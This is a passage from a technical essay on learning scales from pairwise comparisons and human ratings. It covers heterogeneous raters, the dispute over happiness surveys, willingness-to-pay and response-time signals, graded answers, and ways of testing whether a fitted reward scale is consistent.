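Modelling rater quality clearly helped to find the best item when some raters were unreliable, but it barely changed the rest of the ranking. With unscreened raters, the methods' rank correlations with the reference were all between 0.837 and 0.843. Neither rank correlation nor success at finding the best item depends on the spacing between items, so the tests don't show whether BBQ's gaps are more accurate.

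They might not be if raters differed in sharpness. If BBQ used the owner's scale from the pooling example and set the housemate's quality to match the 73% at a gap of 1, it would predict 74% at a gap of 2, but the housemate actually gets 88% right. The prediction is too low because coin-tossing limits a rater's accuracy however large the gap is, while low precision doesn't.

A larger concern is that BBQ measures a rater's quality by agreement with the other raters, so someone who consistently applies a different definition of the concept gets a low quality estimate, just as an inattentive rater does. Some of the unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, which Aczel and colleagues describe as systematic disagreement with the majority. The model can only treat these raters as noise. Hinckley's rule for discarding careless judges carried a similar risk.

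Asking the same person twice helps separate noise in individual answers from disagreement between people. Suppose 70% of answers favour A over B. Two answers from different people then disagree 42% of the time. If two answers from the same person also disagree 42% of the time, everyone is equally unsure. If they never disagree, each person has a stable preference, but people differ in which option they prefer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the difference between these two disagreement rates is half of what they call persistent disagreement. They define this as the variance between people's average answers when A counts as +1 and B as −1.

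A third possibility is that many people have no preference and the question forces them to choose. The 70% could come from 40% who prefer A and 60% who choose at random. Offering "no preference" as an answer shows how many such people there are, but doesn't separate noise from disagreement among the rest. Anonymous forced choices give only the 70% figure, so researchers need to both repeat questions to the same people and offer the extra option to tell the three possibilities apart.

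The name "persistent disagreement" is slightly misleading, because two people can score above zero on it while favouring the same state. The owner and the housemate in the pooling example would score 0.06 at a gap of 1 because one is reliably surer than the other. The theorem also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. If it does, people's views will look more settled than they are.

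### Averaging over a mixed population

So far the aim has been to recover one shared scale, but developers of language models often want to find the response with the highest average reward across people who want different things. Suppose 75% of people mildly prefer response A, with a reward difference of 1, and 25% strongly prefer B, with a difference of 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 55% of choices favour A, but B has the higher average reward by 0.5. If everybody preferred A by 0.2 instead, A would have the higher average, but 55% of choices would still favour A, so a developer who sees only anonymous choices can't tell which population produced them.

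Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of people, no method can use pairwise choices to rank the responses by average reward without information about who made each choice. The proof covers every continuous link function, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model doesn't help.

Fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which they beat the alternatives. This can favour a response that nobody likes much. In one of the paper's examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the other lengths, so they rank first.

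The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers included. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using respondents' political groups as types. Varying how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top-ranked answer for 136, even though the average rewards stayed the same.

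If the developer knows which two answers came from the same person, a partial correction is possible, because such pairs show how much reward differences vary between people. A complete correction is possible if someone of every type judges every pair and the developer keeps only unanimous answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of everyone picking A rather than everyone picking B equal the sum of the types' reward differences, so dividing by the number of types gives the average difference. In a test with three simulated types, the learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of pairs, against 89.6% with ordinary training. This method discards every disagreement, and the paper proves that with more than three types, any training method of this direct kind must do so. Learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the results avoids discarding them.

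However, an average of rewards is meaningful only if people's units are comparable. The 25% with a difference of 5 might want B very much, or they might answer more carefully. Shirali and colleagues rule out the second explanation by assuming that every type has the same link function. If that assumption is wrong, the average gives careful people more weight, and recording who answered doesn't solve the problem.

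Developers who don't know the types can't always infer them from the answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a simple example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If half the people want longer responses and the other half want shorter ones equally strongly, people split 50 to 50 on every pair. The split would be the same if their preferences were stronger or weaker, or if nobody had any.

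Offering three options at once can distinguish people with no preference from a group split between opposite preferences. With a short, a medium and a long response, evenly spaced, people with no preference choose the medium one 33% of the time. If each step up in length raises the reward by 1 for half the people and lowers it by 1 for the rest, they choose the medium one 24% of the time. If each step changes the reward by 2, they choose it 12% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an earlier theorem from econometrics, which shows that one choice among three options per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes unlimited people, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, enough variety in those features, and preferences that are unrelated to which options a person sees. Many varied pairs from each person would also work, but the number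 needed grows with the number of features.

In their experiment, each simulated person had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and answered one question. The method predicted the opposite types' preferences with 58% accuracy from choices among three options, compared with 52% and 55% from choices between two. Given everyone's type and plenty of data, it reached 76% and 77%. So a third option helps, but in practice a single answer per person still reveals little.

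Pairwise comparisons reveal more if the analyst assumes exactly two types that both follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that the win rates then identify both types, except in special cases that have probability zero, such as types with exactly opposite preferences in equal numbers. Fang and colleagues report that identifying both types requires at least five items, with every pair compared. This number is plausible because four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns (three reward differences for each type, and the types' shares of the population), whereas five items give ten win rates for nine unknowns. Full rankings can identify many more types, up to 24 with ten items under the Plackett-Luce model, again with rare exceptions.

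I would expect the result for pairs to be fragile in practice.

It infers the types from small departures from a single Bradley-Terry model, but a slightly different link function can also produce such departures, as in the pooling example.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have developed this argument furthest, for surveys that ask people how happy they are. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers can't show which of two groups is happier on average without strong assumptions.

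Their argument starts from the fact that an answer like "pretty happy" covers a range of an underlying continuous scale. One group has the higher average under every monotone transformation of that scale only if, at every level of happiness, the share of its members above that level is at least as large as the other group's share. This is the earlier condition on sorted lists, applied to whole distributions. Analysts usually assume that happiness is normally distributed within each group, and two normal distributions with different spreads always violate the condition.

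For example, suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. B has the larger share of people above a level of 2. Replacing each value h with e^h stretches the top of the scale, and the means become 4.48 for A and 4.57 for B. In general, the transformation e^(ch) reverses the ranking of the means once c passes 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²), where μ and σ are each group's mean and standard deviation. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, c is negative, and −e^(ch) reverses the ranking by stretching the bottom of the scale. Estimated spreads are practically never equal, so one of these transformations can almost always reverse the ranking.

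Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, re-examined nine well-known findings about happiness, none of which followed from the order of the answers alone. The findings concerned national income, age, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, differences between countries, the US housing programme Moving to Opportunity, marriage, children, a decline in women's happiness, and disability.

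Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a possible reversal may still be implausible. They consider only changes to the numbers attached to the answers, and prove that no such change can reverse an effect that moves every cumulative share in the same direction. For instance, if unemployed people are more likely to be at or below each point on the scale, their average is lower under any increasing set of numbers.

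The two sides reach different conclusions about national income and happiness. As income per person rose in the United States between 1973 and 2006, fewer people called themselves "very happy", but fewer also called themselves "not too happy". Average happiness fell slightly if the answers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, but it rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik found that no numbering makes this rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang did find significant reversals, because their model also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Nobody observes that variation, so Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on it highly speculative. But the assumption that there is none, or that it doesn't matter, is also untested.

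Reversing a result on a long scale requires very uneven steps. On a scale from 0 to 10, the transformation e^h makes the step from 9 to 10 about 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Kaiser and Vendrik analysed about 558,000 answers on such a scale from a German survey that follows the same people over time. No renumbering of the scale could make unemployment appear beneficial. Renumbering could make income appear harmful in a simple analysis, but only if each step was 24 times as large as the one before. Once they controlled for other circumstances, no renumbering could do so.

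They also cite evidence that people treat the steps on these scales as roughly equal. The economist Bernard van Praag asked 361 people to assign numbers to five verbal labels. On a range from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.09 for "very bad", 0.20 for "bad", 0.47 for "not bad, not good", 0.67 for "good" and 0.87 for "very good". Results were similar when people drew lines of different lengths instead. In a Dutch survey, people rated their happiness both with ten numbered options and with a continuous slider. Apart from the lowest options, which few people chose, each option covered between 0.4 and 1.8 times as much of the slider as the one below it.

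This evidence makes extreme transformations hard to believe, but it is less direct than it looks. A slider is also a self-report, and if people use it unevenly too, comparing it with numbered options won't reveal that. Ratings of height are a better check because height can be measured independently, and people's ratings of their own height are close to linear. But height may be easier to rate evenly than happiness. Response times may offer another check, since people tend to answer faster when the difference is large.

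Results from short scales are easier to reverse by changing the spacing between answers. Kaiser and Vendrik matched the three answers in the American survey to a ten-point question in another survey, and estimated that the step between the top two answers is 0.62 times the step between the bottom two. The income effect changes sign at a ratio of 0.47, which they accept is not much more extreme. With Bond and Lang's method, a significant reversal would need a ratio of 0.01.

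All of this concerns the shape of a scale that everyone shares. Kaiser and Vendrik set aside differences between people. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way and consistently found that they don't. In Van Praag's data, the margins of error on the averages imply a standard deviation between people of about 0.12 for "good", which is more than half the distance from "good" to "very good".

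Differences in how people use the scale largely cancel out in the averages of big groups if they are unrelated to what the researcher is comparing. Researchers may then be able to compare the averages of 10,000 employed and 10,000 unemployed people even if two individuals' answers are hard to compare. The differences don't cancel if the circumstance being studied also changes how people use the scale. For example, if people who become disabled gradually lower their standard for a "good" life, their ratings will recover more than their happiness does. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

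## Collecting information about the size of differences

Spacing matters when someone trades one concept off against another. Suppose the laptop's owner wants the robot to keep the mug away from the laptop but also to be quick, so the robot adds each path's closeness to the laptop to the time it takes and chooses the path with the lower total. Path X has a closeness of 0.5 and a time of 0.3, for a total of 0.8. Path Y has a closeness of 0.8 and a time of 0.1, for a total of 0.9, so the robot should take X. If the robot has instead learned the square root of closeness, which puts every state in the same order, the totals are 1.01 for X and 0.99 for Y, and it takes Y.

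Giving closeness a different weight doesn't solve this. With the square root, X beats Y only if the weight on closeness is above 1.07. Suppose another path has a closeness of 0.2 and takes no extra time, while its alternative has a closeness of 0 and takes 0.3 extra. The first should win because its total is lower (0.2 versus 0.3), but with the square root it wins only if the weight is below 0.67, so no weight gets both choices right.

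Comparing whole paths gives some information about spacing, because it measures differences in closeness against differences in time. If the owner prefers X to Y, then reducing closeness from 0.8 to 0.5 is worth more to her than 0.2 of time.

### Two impossibility results

Developers of language models face the same trade-off between prompts, because training that improves some answers makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 examples during an ordinary training run on human comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

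They then proved that a developer can't always identify the best model from comparisons of responses. In their theorem, the data record which of two responses to the same prompt the developer prefers, for any number of prompts. The developer's preferences over whole models satisfy standard axioms, which imply that a model's value is the sum of its rewards across prompts. No algorithm can pick the best model from these data for every possible preference and every set of available models.

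The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose one model answers a medical question better and the other answers a question about style better. One developer cares more about the medical question, and another cares more about style. Both developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they supply identical data. The algorithm therefore has to pick the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

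We could settle the example by asking the developer an ordinal question, either which of the two models is better or which of the two improvements matters more. The theorem doesn't apply when one available model is best on every prompt, and it doesn't establish how much worse the chosen model might be.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate the size of the loss. They describe a language model as a fixed set of m strategies, learned in its initial training, and a router that assigns each query to a strategy. Later training changes only the router. Queries far outnumber strategies, and the router can't tell all queries apart. The developer can make unlimited, error-free comparisons between any two strategies on any query.

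Even then, for any initial model and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the best router's average utility is at least on the order of √m times that of the router the algorithm produces, where m is the number of strategies. With a hundred times as many strategies, this lower bound is ten times as large.

The proof treats queries as voters and strategies as candidates. The table gives a version of the paper's smallest example, in which the router can't tell three queries apart and must use one strategy for all of them.

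| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best choice, although it doesn't come first on any query. If C's utility were 0.1 on each query, every comparison would have the same result, but A would be best. Standard training picks A in both cases because A has the highest Borda count. The proof of the general result divides the queries into groups that every possible router treats nearly alike, then chooses utilities so that different groups need different strategies.

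Zhao and colleagues think careful reasoning is a strategy like C. Rechecking each step helps across many problems but looks wasteful on any easy one. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, choose between two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with rechecking and one without. It chose the answer without rechecking for a substantial majority of the questions. Because the model was standing in for human raters, this is only indirect evidence about them.

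Their theorem doesn't rule out inferring strength from noisy choices with a logistic link. But a second theorem shows that whether this works depends on the exact curve. If the chance of preferring response 1 is u₁/(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities, the loss can be on the order of m. With this formula, multiplying all the utilities for one query by 10 doesn't change the probabilities, so we can't tell from the data which queries matter more.

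Where success is nearly all-or-nothing, raters can declare a tie unless one response is much better. Developers can also collect a few numerical ratings. According to an earlier theorem from voting theory, a number of ratings that grows only as (log m)² keeps the loss within a constant factor. Both impossibility results concern the worst case, so comparisons may still work well on a particular task.

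### Willingness to pay

To measure how much better one response was than another, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget for all the prompts, to replace the worse response with the better one. They trained a reward r so that r(better) − r(worse) was as close as possible to the stated payment. They proved that this method always finds the best model if it has payments for every pair of responses to every prompt.

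The proof assumes that utility is *quasi-linear* in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent. Money then links the prompts the way time linked paths X and Y. An improvement worth $5 justifies giving up four improvements worth $1 each.

Combining several people's payments requires another assumption. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, arguing that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which model is best. That is true for one person's reward, but across people the division erases real differences in how much they care, as standardising ratings does.

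Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgments. They reported that naming a payment took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response. A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% lower mean squared error than one trained on the choices alone.

That result shows that the payments contain a consistent signal, but it is weak evidence that they measure how much an improvement matters. The benchmark is itself a set of stated payments, which favours a model trained on payments. If labellers consistently state too high a payment for long answers, the model will learn to do the same and score well. The squared error also depends on units, so a model trained on choices could get the relative sizes of improvements right and still score badly unless someone rescaled its output. Finally, labellers didn't pay the amounts they stated, and they may have exaggerated more for some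 improvements than for others, which would distort the proportions in a way that exaggerating every payment by the same factor would not.

Another of their experiments is more convincing because the target is a choice. Labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. In 401 cases, training on payments favoured the model that the labeller preferred overall 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and there the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (They add up to more than 100% because some labellers were indifferent.)

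The language model trained on the full set of payments produced the preferred response about as often as one trained on choices, 51.6% against 51.1%. Weighting each prompt by its payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on payments did worse on matters of style. This pattern is expected if payments shift the training towards prompts that people consider important.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that the payments don't have a logistic distribution, and they take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. I don't think it is, because the model's logistic curve describes the noise when people judge one pair repeatedly and doesn't constrain how gaps vary from one pair to another.

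### Response times

People usually answer faster when a difference is large. Psychologists call this the *chronometric effect*, and they have found it for brightness, the size of numbers and choices between foods. Response times could therefore provide information about the size of a difference, and software can record them with almost no extra effort.

Liu and Netzer (2023) used the effect in *Happy Times* to answer Bond and Lang's objection to happiness surveys. In their simplest case, the only possible answers are "happy" and "unhappy". A person with happiness h answers "happy" if h is above a threshold τ, and takes time c(|h − τ|) to answer. The function c is decreasing, but its shape can be unknown. Everyone has the same τ and c, although the result also allows for random variation in speed.

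People who answer "happy" within two seconds are then exactly those whose happiness exceeds the threshold by more than a certain distance. Those who answer within one second exceed it by more than some larger distance. Counting answers by time therefore compares two groups at every level of happiness. Group A has at least as large a share as group B above every level if and only if two conditions hold at every time t:

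- At least as large a share of A as of B has answered "happy" by then.
- No larger a share of A than of B has answered "unhappy" by then.

Without response times, the same conclusion would require that nobody in A answers "unhappy" and nobody in B answers "happy".

A weaker condition is enough to show that A is happier than B on average. Suppose 30% of A and 20% of B answer "happy" within two seconds, while 20% of A and 15% of B answer "unhappy" in that time. A has a larger share of very unhappy people, so it isn't ahead at every level of happiness. But its 10-point lead in quick "happy" answers is larger than its 5-point excess of quick "unhappy" answers. If the same is true for every time limit, A has the higher average.

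This second result depends on c being the same on both sides of the threshold. Equally quick "happy" and "unhappy" answers then indicate equal distances from the threshold, which rules out transformations that stretch only the top of the scale. The times still don't determine the spacing on either side, because c is unknown.

Liu and Netzer tested the chronometric effect in an online survey of about 8,000 people. Respondents answered each question and then refined their answer, for example by choosing between "very happy" and "moderately happy". If the effect exists, people who choose the more extreme refinement should have answered the first question faster. On average, they did so in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Liu and Netzer had adjusted each person's times for general speed, using how long that person took to give their marital status.

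They then compared social groups. In the version with two answers, they could tell from response times which group had the higher average in every comparison about attitudes to risk and about satisfaction with work and social life. They often could not do so for patience, and results were mixed for overall happiness, trust and politics. In the version with three answers, they could not tell which group had the higher average in any comparison, because a slow answer in the middle category could come from someone near either threshold. Researchers who can record response times may therefore learn more from two options than from three. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) applies a related method to large representative surveys.

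When someone chooses repeatedly between the items in each of two pairs, response times can show which pair has the larger gap. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, assume that the perceived difference between two items varies symmetrically around the true gap, and that a larger perceived difference always means a faster answer. If someone chooses A over B 80% of the time, the perceived difference falls below zero in the other 20% of choices. By symmetry, it exceeds twice the true gap in another 20%, which are the fastest quarter of the choices of A (20 out of 80). The response time that separates this quarter from the rest therefore corresponds to twice the true gap. Repeating the calculation for another pair gives a second time, and the pair with the shorter time has the larger gap.

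Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method lets the noise differ between pairs, so it could allow for consistent choices between items that differ only slightly. But it corrects for unequal noise only if response speed depends on the size of the perceived difference and not on how easily people can compare the items. Savage's boy always chose the better bicycle over the ordinary one, although the gap was small. He would probably choose quickly because the comparison is so easy, and his speed would then wrongly suggest a large gap.

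Response times may also make it possible to average preferences across anonymous people, which Shirali and colleagues proved impossible with choices alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the utility difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary at b or −b. Ignoring the response times gives the Bradley-Terry model.

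Response times would distinguish the two populations in the earlier example, where 55% of choices favoured response A either because everyone slightly preferred it or because most people mildly preferred A while a minority strongly preferred B. Under the drift-diffusion model, choices of B in the divided population take about two-thirds as long as choices of A, because more than half of them come from people with strong preferences, who choose faster. In the uniform population, both choices take equally long on average.

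Echenique and colleagues give each answer a weight that depends on how long it took, with opposite signs for the two choices. They prove that the expected average of these weights equals the average utility difference, however much people differ and even if each person answers only once. Their method also estimates b from the response times. On simulated data and on real choices between earlier and later payments, it performed about as well as a version that was given b in advance. Estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data they used.

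The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. A cautious person, who waits for more evidence before answering, would look like someone with weaker preferences. So response times don't remove the earlier difficulty of telling careful people from enthusiastic ones.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Response times vary with reading speed, text length and other factors besides strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only among similar comparisons by the same annotator. If an annotator makes three such choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair the largest gap in reward and the last pair the smallest.

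The training applies the Plackett-Luce ranking model to the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. It adds a gap of zero to the bottom of every ranking, so the model being trained also has to score each preferred response above the rejected one. When a group has only one comparison, the method is identical to Bradley-Terry.

ResponseRank assumes only that the signal rises or falls with preference strength within each group, so it also works with signals other than response time. It turns the signal into comparisons of gaps, which can in principle identify an interval scale.

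In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% as much data. It also recovered the spacing better, with a higher correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps. Another method, which used the numerical values of the times directly, did worse than Bradley-Terry because it did not account for differences in speed between annotators.

Results for response times were less encouraging on real data. Echenique and colleagues note that standard data sets of preferences between language-model responses don't yet include response times. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which does, and which has four annotations of each pair from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. Response time was a poor signal of preference strength in this data. The annotators also had to rate strength, judge several categories and justify their answers, which probably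 obscured any relationship between speed and strength.

Ranking by agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking by the annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414).

The success of annotator agreement needs careful interpretation, because agreement is a form of choice frequency. A pair that splits the four annotators evenly counts as a weak preference, even if all four feel strongly. Better accuracy on RewardBench 2 also shows only that the model picks the better response more often, not that the gaps have the right sizes.

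### Graded answers

A researcher can ask whether one response is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better" than another, instead of inferring the strength of the preference. Developers have usually assigned numbers to these answers by hand. When training Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta tried adding 3, 2, 1 or 0 to the required reward gap, depending on the answer. Developers using the HelpSteer2 data multiplied the training loss by 3, 2 or 1. These numbers determine the spacing that the model learns, but nothing in the answers supports them.

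Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between the answers instead. Let s be the reward gap between two responses. The probability that the answer lies below a boundary ζ is

1 / (1 + e^−(ζ − s)).

The probability of an answer is the difference between the values at its two boundaries. Suppose the boundaries between the seven answers are at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The table shows what people would answer about a gap of 2.

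| Answer | Range of the perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| About equal, or worse | Below 0.5 | 18% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 35% |
| Significantly better | Above 3 | 27% |

Training estimates the rewards and boundaries together, so the data can show, for instance, that "better" covers a wider range than "slightly better". The estimated spacing still depends on the assumptions that the curve is logistic and that everyone uses the same boundaries.

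If every gap falls between the right boundaries, no finite solution is best, as with flawless traces. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalise large boundaries, and the strength of the penalty affects the unit of the scale.

On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, their model predicted the exact answer 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When they trained models with the older methods and fitted boundaries afterwards, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among seven answers would be exactly right 14% of the time, so the older methods had learned almost nothing about strength.

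The new model's advantage was less clear in picking the preferred response. The version with symmetric boundaries had the highest average score in 7 of 12 combinations of test, training data and base model. It was also robust to labeling errors. When the researchers shifted every label by one level, accuracy on the original RewardBench hardly changed, because the boundaries shifted too.

Afsharrad and colleagues also emphasise that their model's mistakes are much less severe than those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Their model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the Bradley-Terry model, and its average gap in the wrong direction was 0.50 instead of 3.83. The drop in the number of errors is real progress, but the drop in their size is hard to interpret because the two models' rewards have different units and the penalty on the boundaries tends to keep the new model's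 rewards small. Dividing the size of each model's errors by the typical size of its gaps would give a fairer comparison.

People may also change what they mean by an answer. Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026), in *Rating or comparing?*, warn that over many trials people adjust their internal standard to the items they have seen and bunch their ratings on a few numbers. They were describing ratings of single items, but ratings of differences may well drift too, so that someone who has just seen several huge differences starts calling moderate ones "slight". Presenting large and small differences in random order would at least keep this drift from favouring one part of the scale.

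*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades single responses as "good", "normal" or "bad", alongside ordinary comparisons. These labels can help a developer decide which responses are acceptable, but they don't show whether the gap in quality between one pair of responses is larger than the gap between another pair.

### Blank cards

People can also judge the relative sizes of gaps between items directly. In the *deck-of-cards method*, a person ranks a few items and puts blank cards between neighbours, with more cards for larger gaps. Two neighbours with no card between them are one unit apart, and each card adds another unit.

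The owner could do this with the five states of the original trace, A to E. If she puts no cards between A and B, two between B and C, three between C and D, and one between D and E, the gaps are 1, 3, 4 and 2 units. Rescaling so that A is 1 and E is 0 gives 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which are the true values.

The calculation gives every card equal value, but the owner may not place cards that consistently. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) therefore treats the number of cards as a noisy graded answer and learns how each person converts the size of a difference into a number of cards. It also splits the task into short sessions with a few items each and updates the estimates after every session.

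In simulations with 768 combinations of settings, the cards made the results significantly more accurate than rankings alone, and the method still worked well when some answers were inconsistent. But the simulated people had a definite scale in mind, which real people may not have. Grillo and Zappalà cite a finding that asking about strength takes only slightly more effort than asking which item is better.

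### Choosing between the methods

The right method depends partly on which assumption is easiest to defend for the concept and the people involved.

| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 6% to 10% more time, by labellers' own estimate | An extra dollar always has the same value to a person | People misstate payments that they don't have to make |
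| Response times | Almost none | Larger differences produce faster answers | Long texts, extra questions, caution or wandering attention also slow people down |
| Agreement among annotators | Several annotators for every pair | People agree more when the difference is larger | Strong but opposite preferences look weak |
| Graded answers | A few more options to choose from | Everyone means the same by "slightly better" | People shift their standards or overuse a few answers |
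| Blank cards | Slightly more effort than ranking | People can judge the relative sizes of neighbouring gaps | Whole numbers of cards are coarse, and sessions may disagree |
| Comparing two gaps | Many questions | People can tell which gap is larger | Mistakes are most common on the near-ties that narrow the range most |

For the laptop's owner, cards look like the best choice. She is teaching one concept, she can see all the positions at once, and she needs to space only a handful of them. The robot could then fit its learned function to those values and use her traces to cover the rest of the space. Response times would help little here, because a trace is one continuous movement with no separate decisions to time. Response times are more promising for large data sets in which thousands of people answer the same simple question.

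The robot still couldn't learn from the cards how long a detour is worth taking. To teach it that, the owner would have to choose between paths like X and Y, or say how many extra seconds she would accept to keep the mug further from the laptop.

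## Testing a fitted scale before relying on it

A low training error shows only that a scale reproduces its training data, so the tests in this section need evidence beyond that data. They check order first, because checking the spacing is pointless if the order is wrong. All of them assume that the scale fitted to the traces measures the right concept and not one confounded with it.

### Order

The standard test is to set aside some comparisons, fit the scale to the rest, and count how many of the held-out pairs it orders correctly. With traces, the owner should set aside whole traces instead of single pairs, because a robot that trains on A over B and B over C can hardly get A over C wrong.

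People contradict themselves, so even a perfect scale won't predict every answer. If the owner picks the state with more of the concept 70% of the time on every pair, no scale can predict more than 70% of her answers. She can estimate this ceiling by answering each question twice and checking how often her answers agree.

A score well below the ceiling means the scale has some of the order wrong. The scale may lack an input or may have been fitted to too few comparisons, or the held-out situations may differ from those in training. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained the same kind of language-model reward on four public data sets, using 10,000 comparisons from each. They tested all four rewards on comparisons from one of the data sets. The reward trained on that data set got 82% of the pairs right, and the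 others got 74% to 78%. The two lowest scores came from data sets that concentrate on safety, while the test covered general requests. Held-out pairs should therefore come from the situations in which the robot will use the scale.

Pukdee and colleagues note that a scale orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap between the two items is smaller than the gap itself. Mistakes on widely separated pairs are therefore a worse sign than mistakes on near-ties, which are normal.

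When researchers know the true order, as in the robot experiments, they can also calculate the Spearman correlation. The table shows three wrong scales for the original five-state trace that pass both tests perfectly.

| Values for A to E | Pairs in the right order | Spearman correlation | Largest drop | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0 (true) | 10 of 10 | 1 | C to D | 0 |
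| 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 10 of 10 | 1 | All equal | 0.08 |
| 1, 0.81, 0.36, 0.04, 0 | 10 of 10 | 1 | B to C | 0.14 |
| 1, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 10 of 10 | 1 | A to B | 0.48 |

The last scale is further from the true values than a scale that assigns 0.54 to every state, which would have an error of 0.39.

### Whether a single scale can fit the win rates

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that A beats B equal φ(A) − φ(B), the difference in their latent values. The log odds must therefore sum to zero around any cycle, since (φ(A) − φ(B)) + (φ(B) − φ(C)) + (φ(C) − φ(A)) = 0.

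Suppose the owner compares three new states many times. She picks A over B in 70% of comparisons, B over C in 70%, and A over C in 60%. The log odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A. They add up to 1.29, but would add up to 0 if the scale fit. Given the first two win rates, A would then beat C 84% of the time. A test that checks only the order would miss the problem, because all three majorities agree with the order A, B, C.

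Xing (2026) proves the converse in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If the log odds around every cycle add up to zero, one scale reproduces all the win rates. On that scale, one item has the value zero, and the value of each other item is the sum of the log odds along any route to it from the first item, since every route gives the same total.

A failure may mean only that the link function is wrong. If A beat C 81% of the time, the sum would be 0.24, and a model with heavy-tailed Cauchy noise would fit all three win rates. But no increasing link function can explain A beating C only 60% of the time, because the gap from A to C contains the gap from A to B, so the predicted win rate must be at least 70%. In that case, the owner may be attending to different things in different pairs, or the answers may come from several people who use the scale differently.

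Chance can also produce a nonzero sum. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the sum is 0.37, so a sum of 1.29 would be strong evidence against a single scale. With 20 comparisons of each pair, the standard error is 0.83, and a sum of 1.29 could easily be due to chance.

Researchers have to run this test on the observed win rates, because a fitted scale's predictions always add up to zero. They also need repeated comparisons of states that are close enough for the owner to make mistakes, because a trace without mistakes gives only infinite log odds.

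A richer network can't remove a cycle from the judgments. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), the first response beats the second in two-thirds of comparisons, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first equally often. If the network's inputs don't distinguish the first response from the third, it gives both the same value and predicts that the first beats the third 50% of the time, when the true rate is 33%. Adding an input that separates them lets the network give them different values, but no scale can fit the cycle. The paper proves that a reward's avoidable loss is the sum of the error from failing to distinguish responses and the error from cycles. In its experiments, the total was often lowest for representations of intermediate detail.

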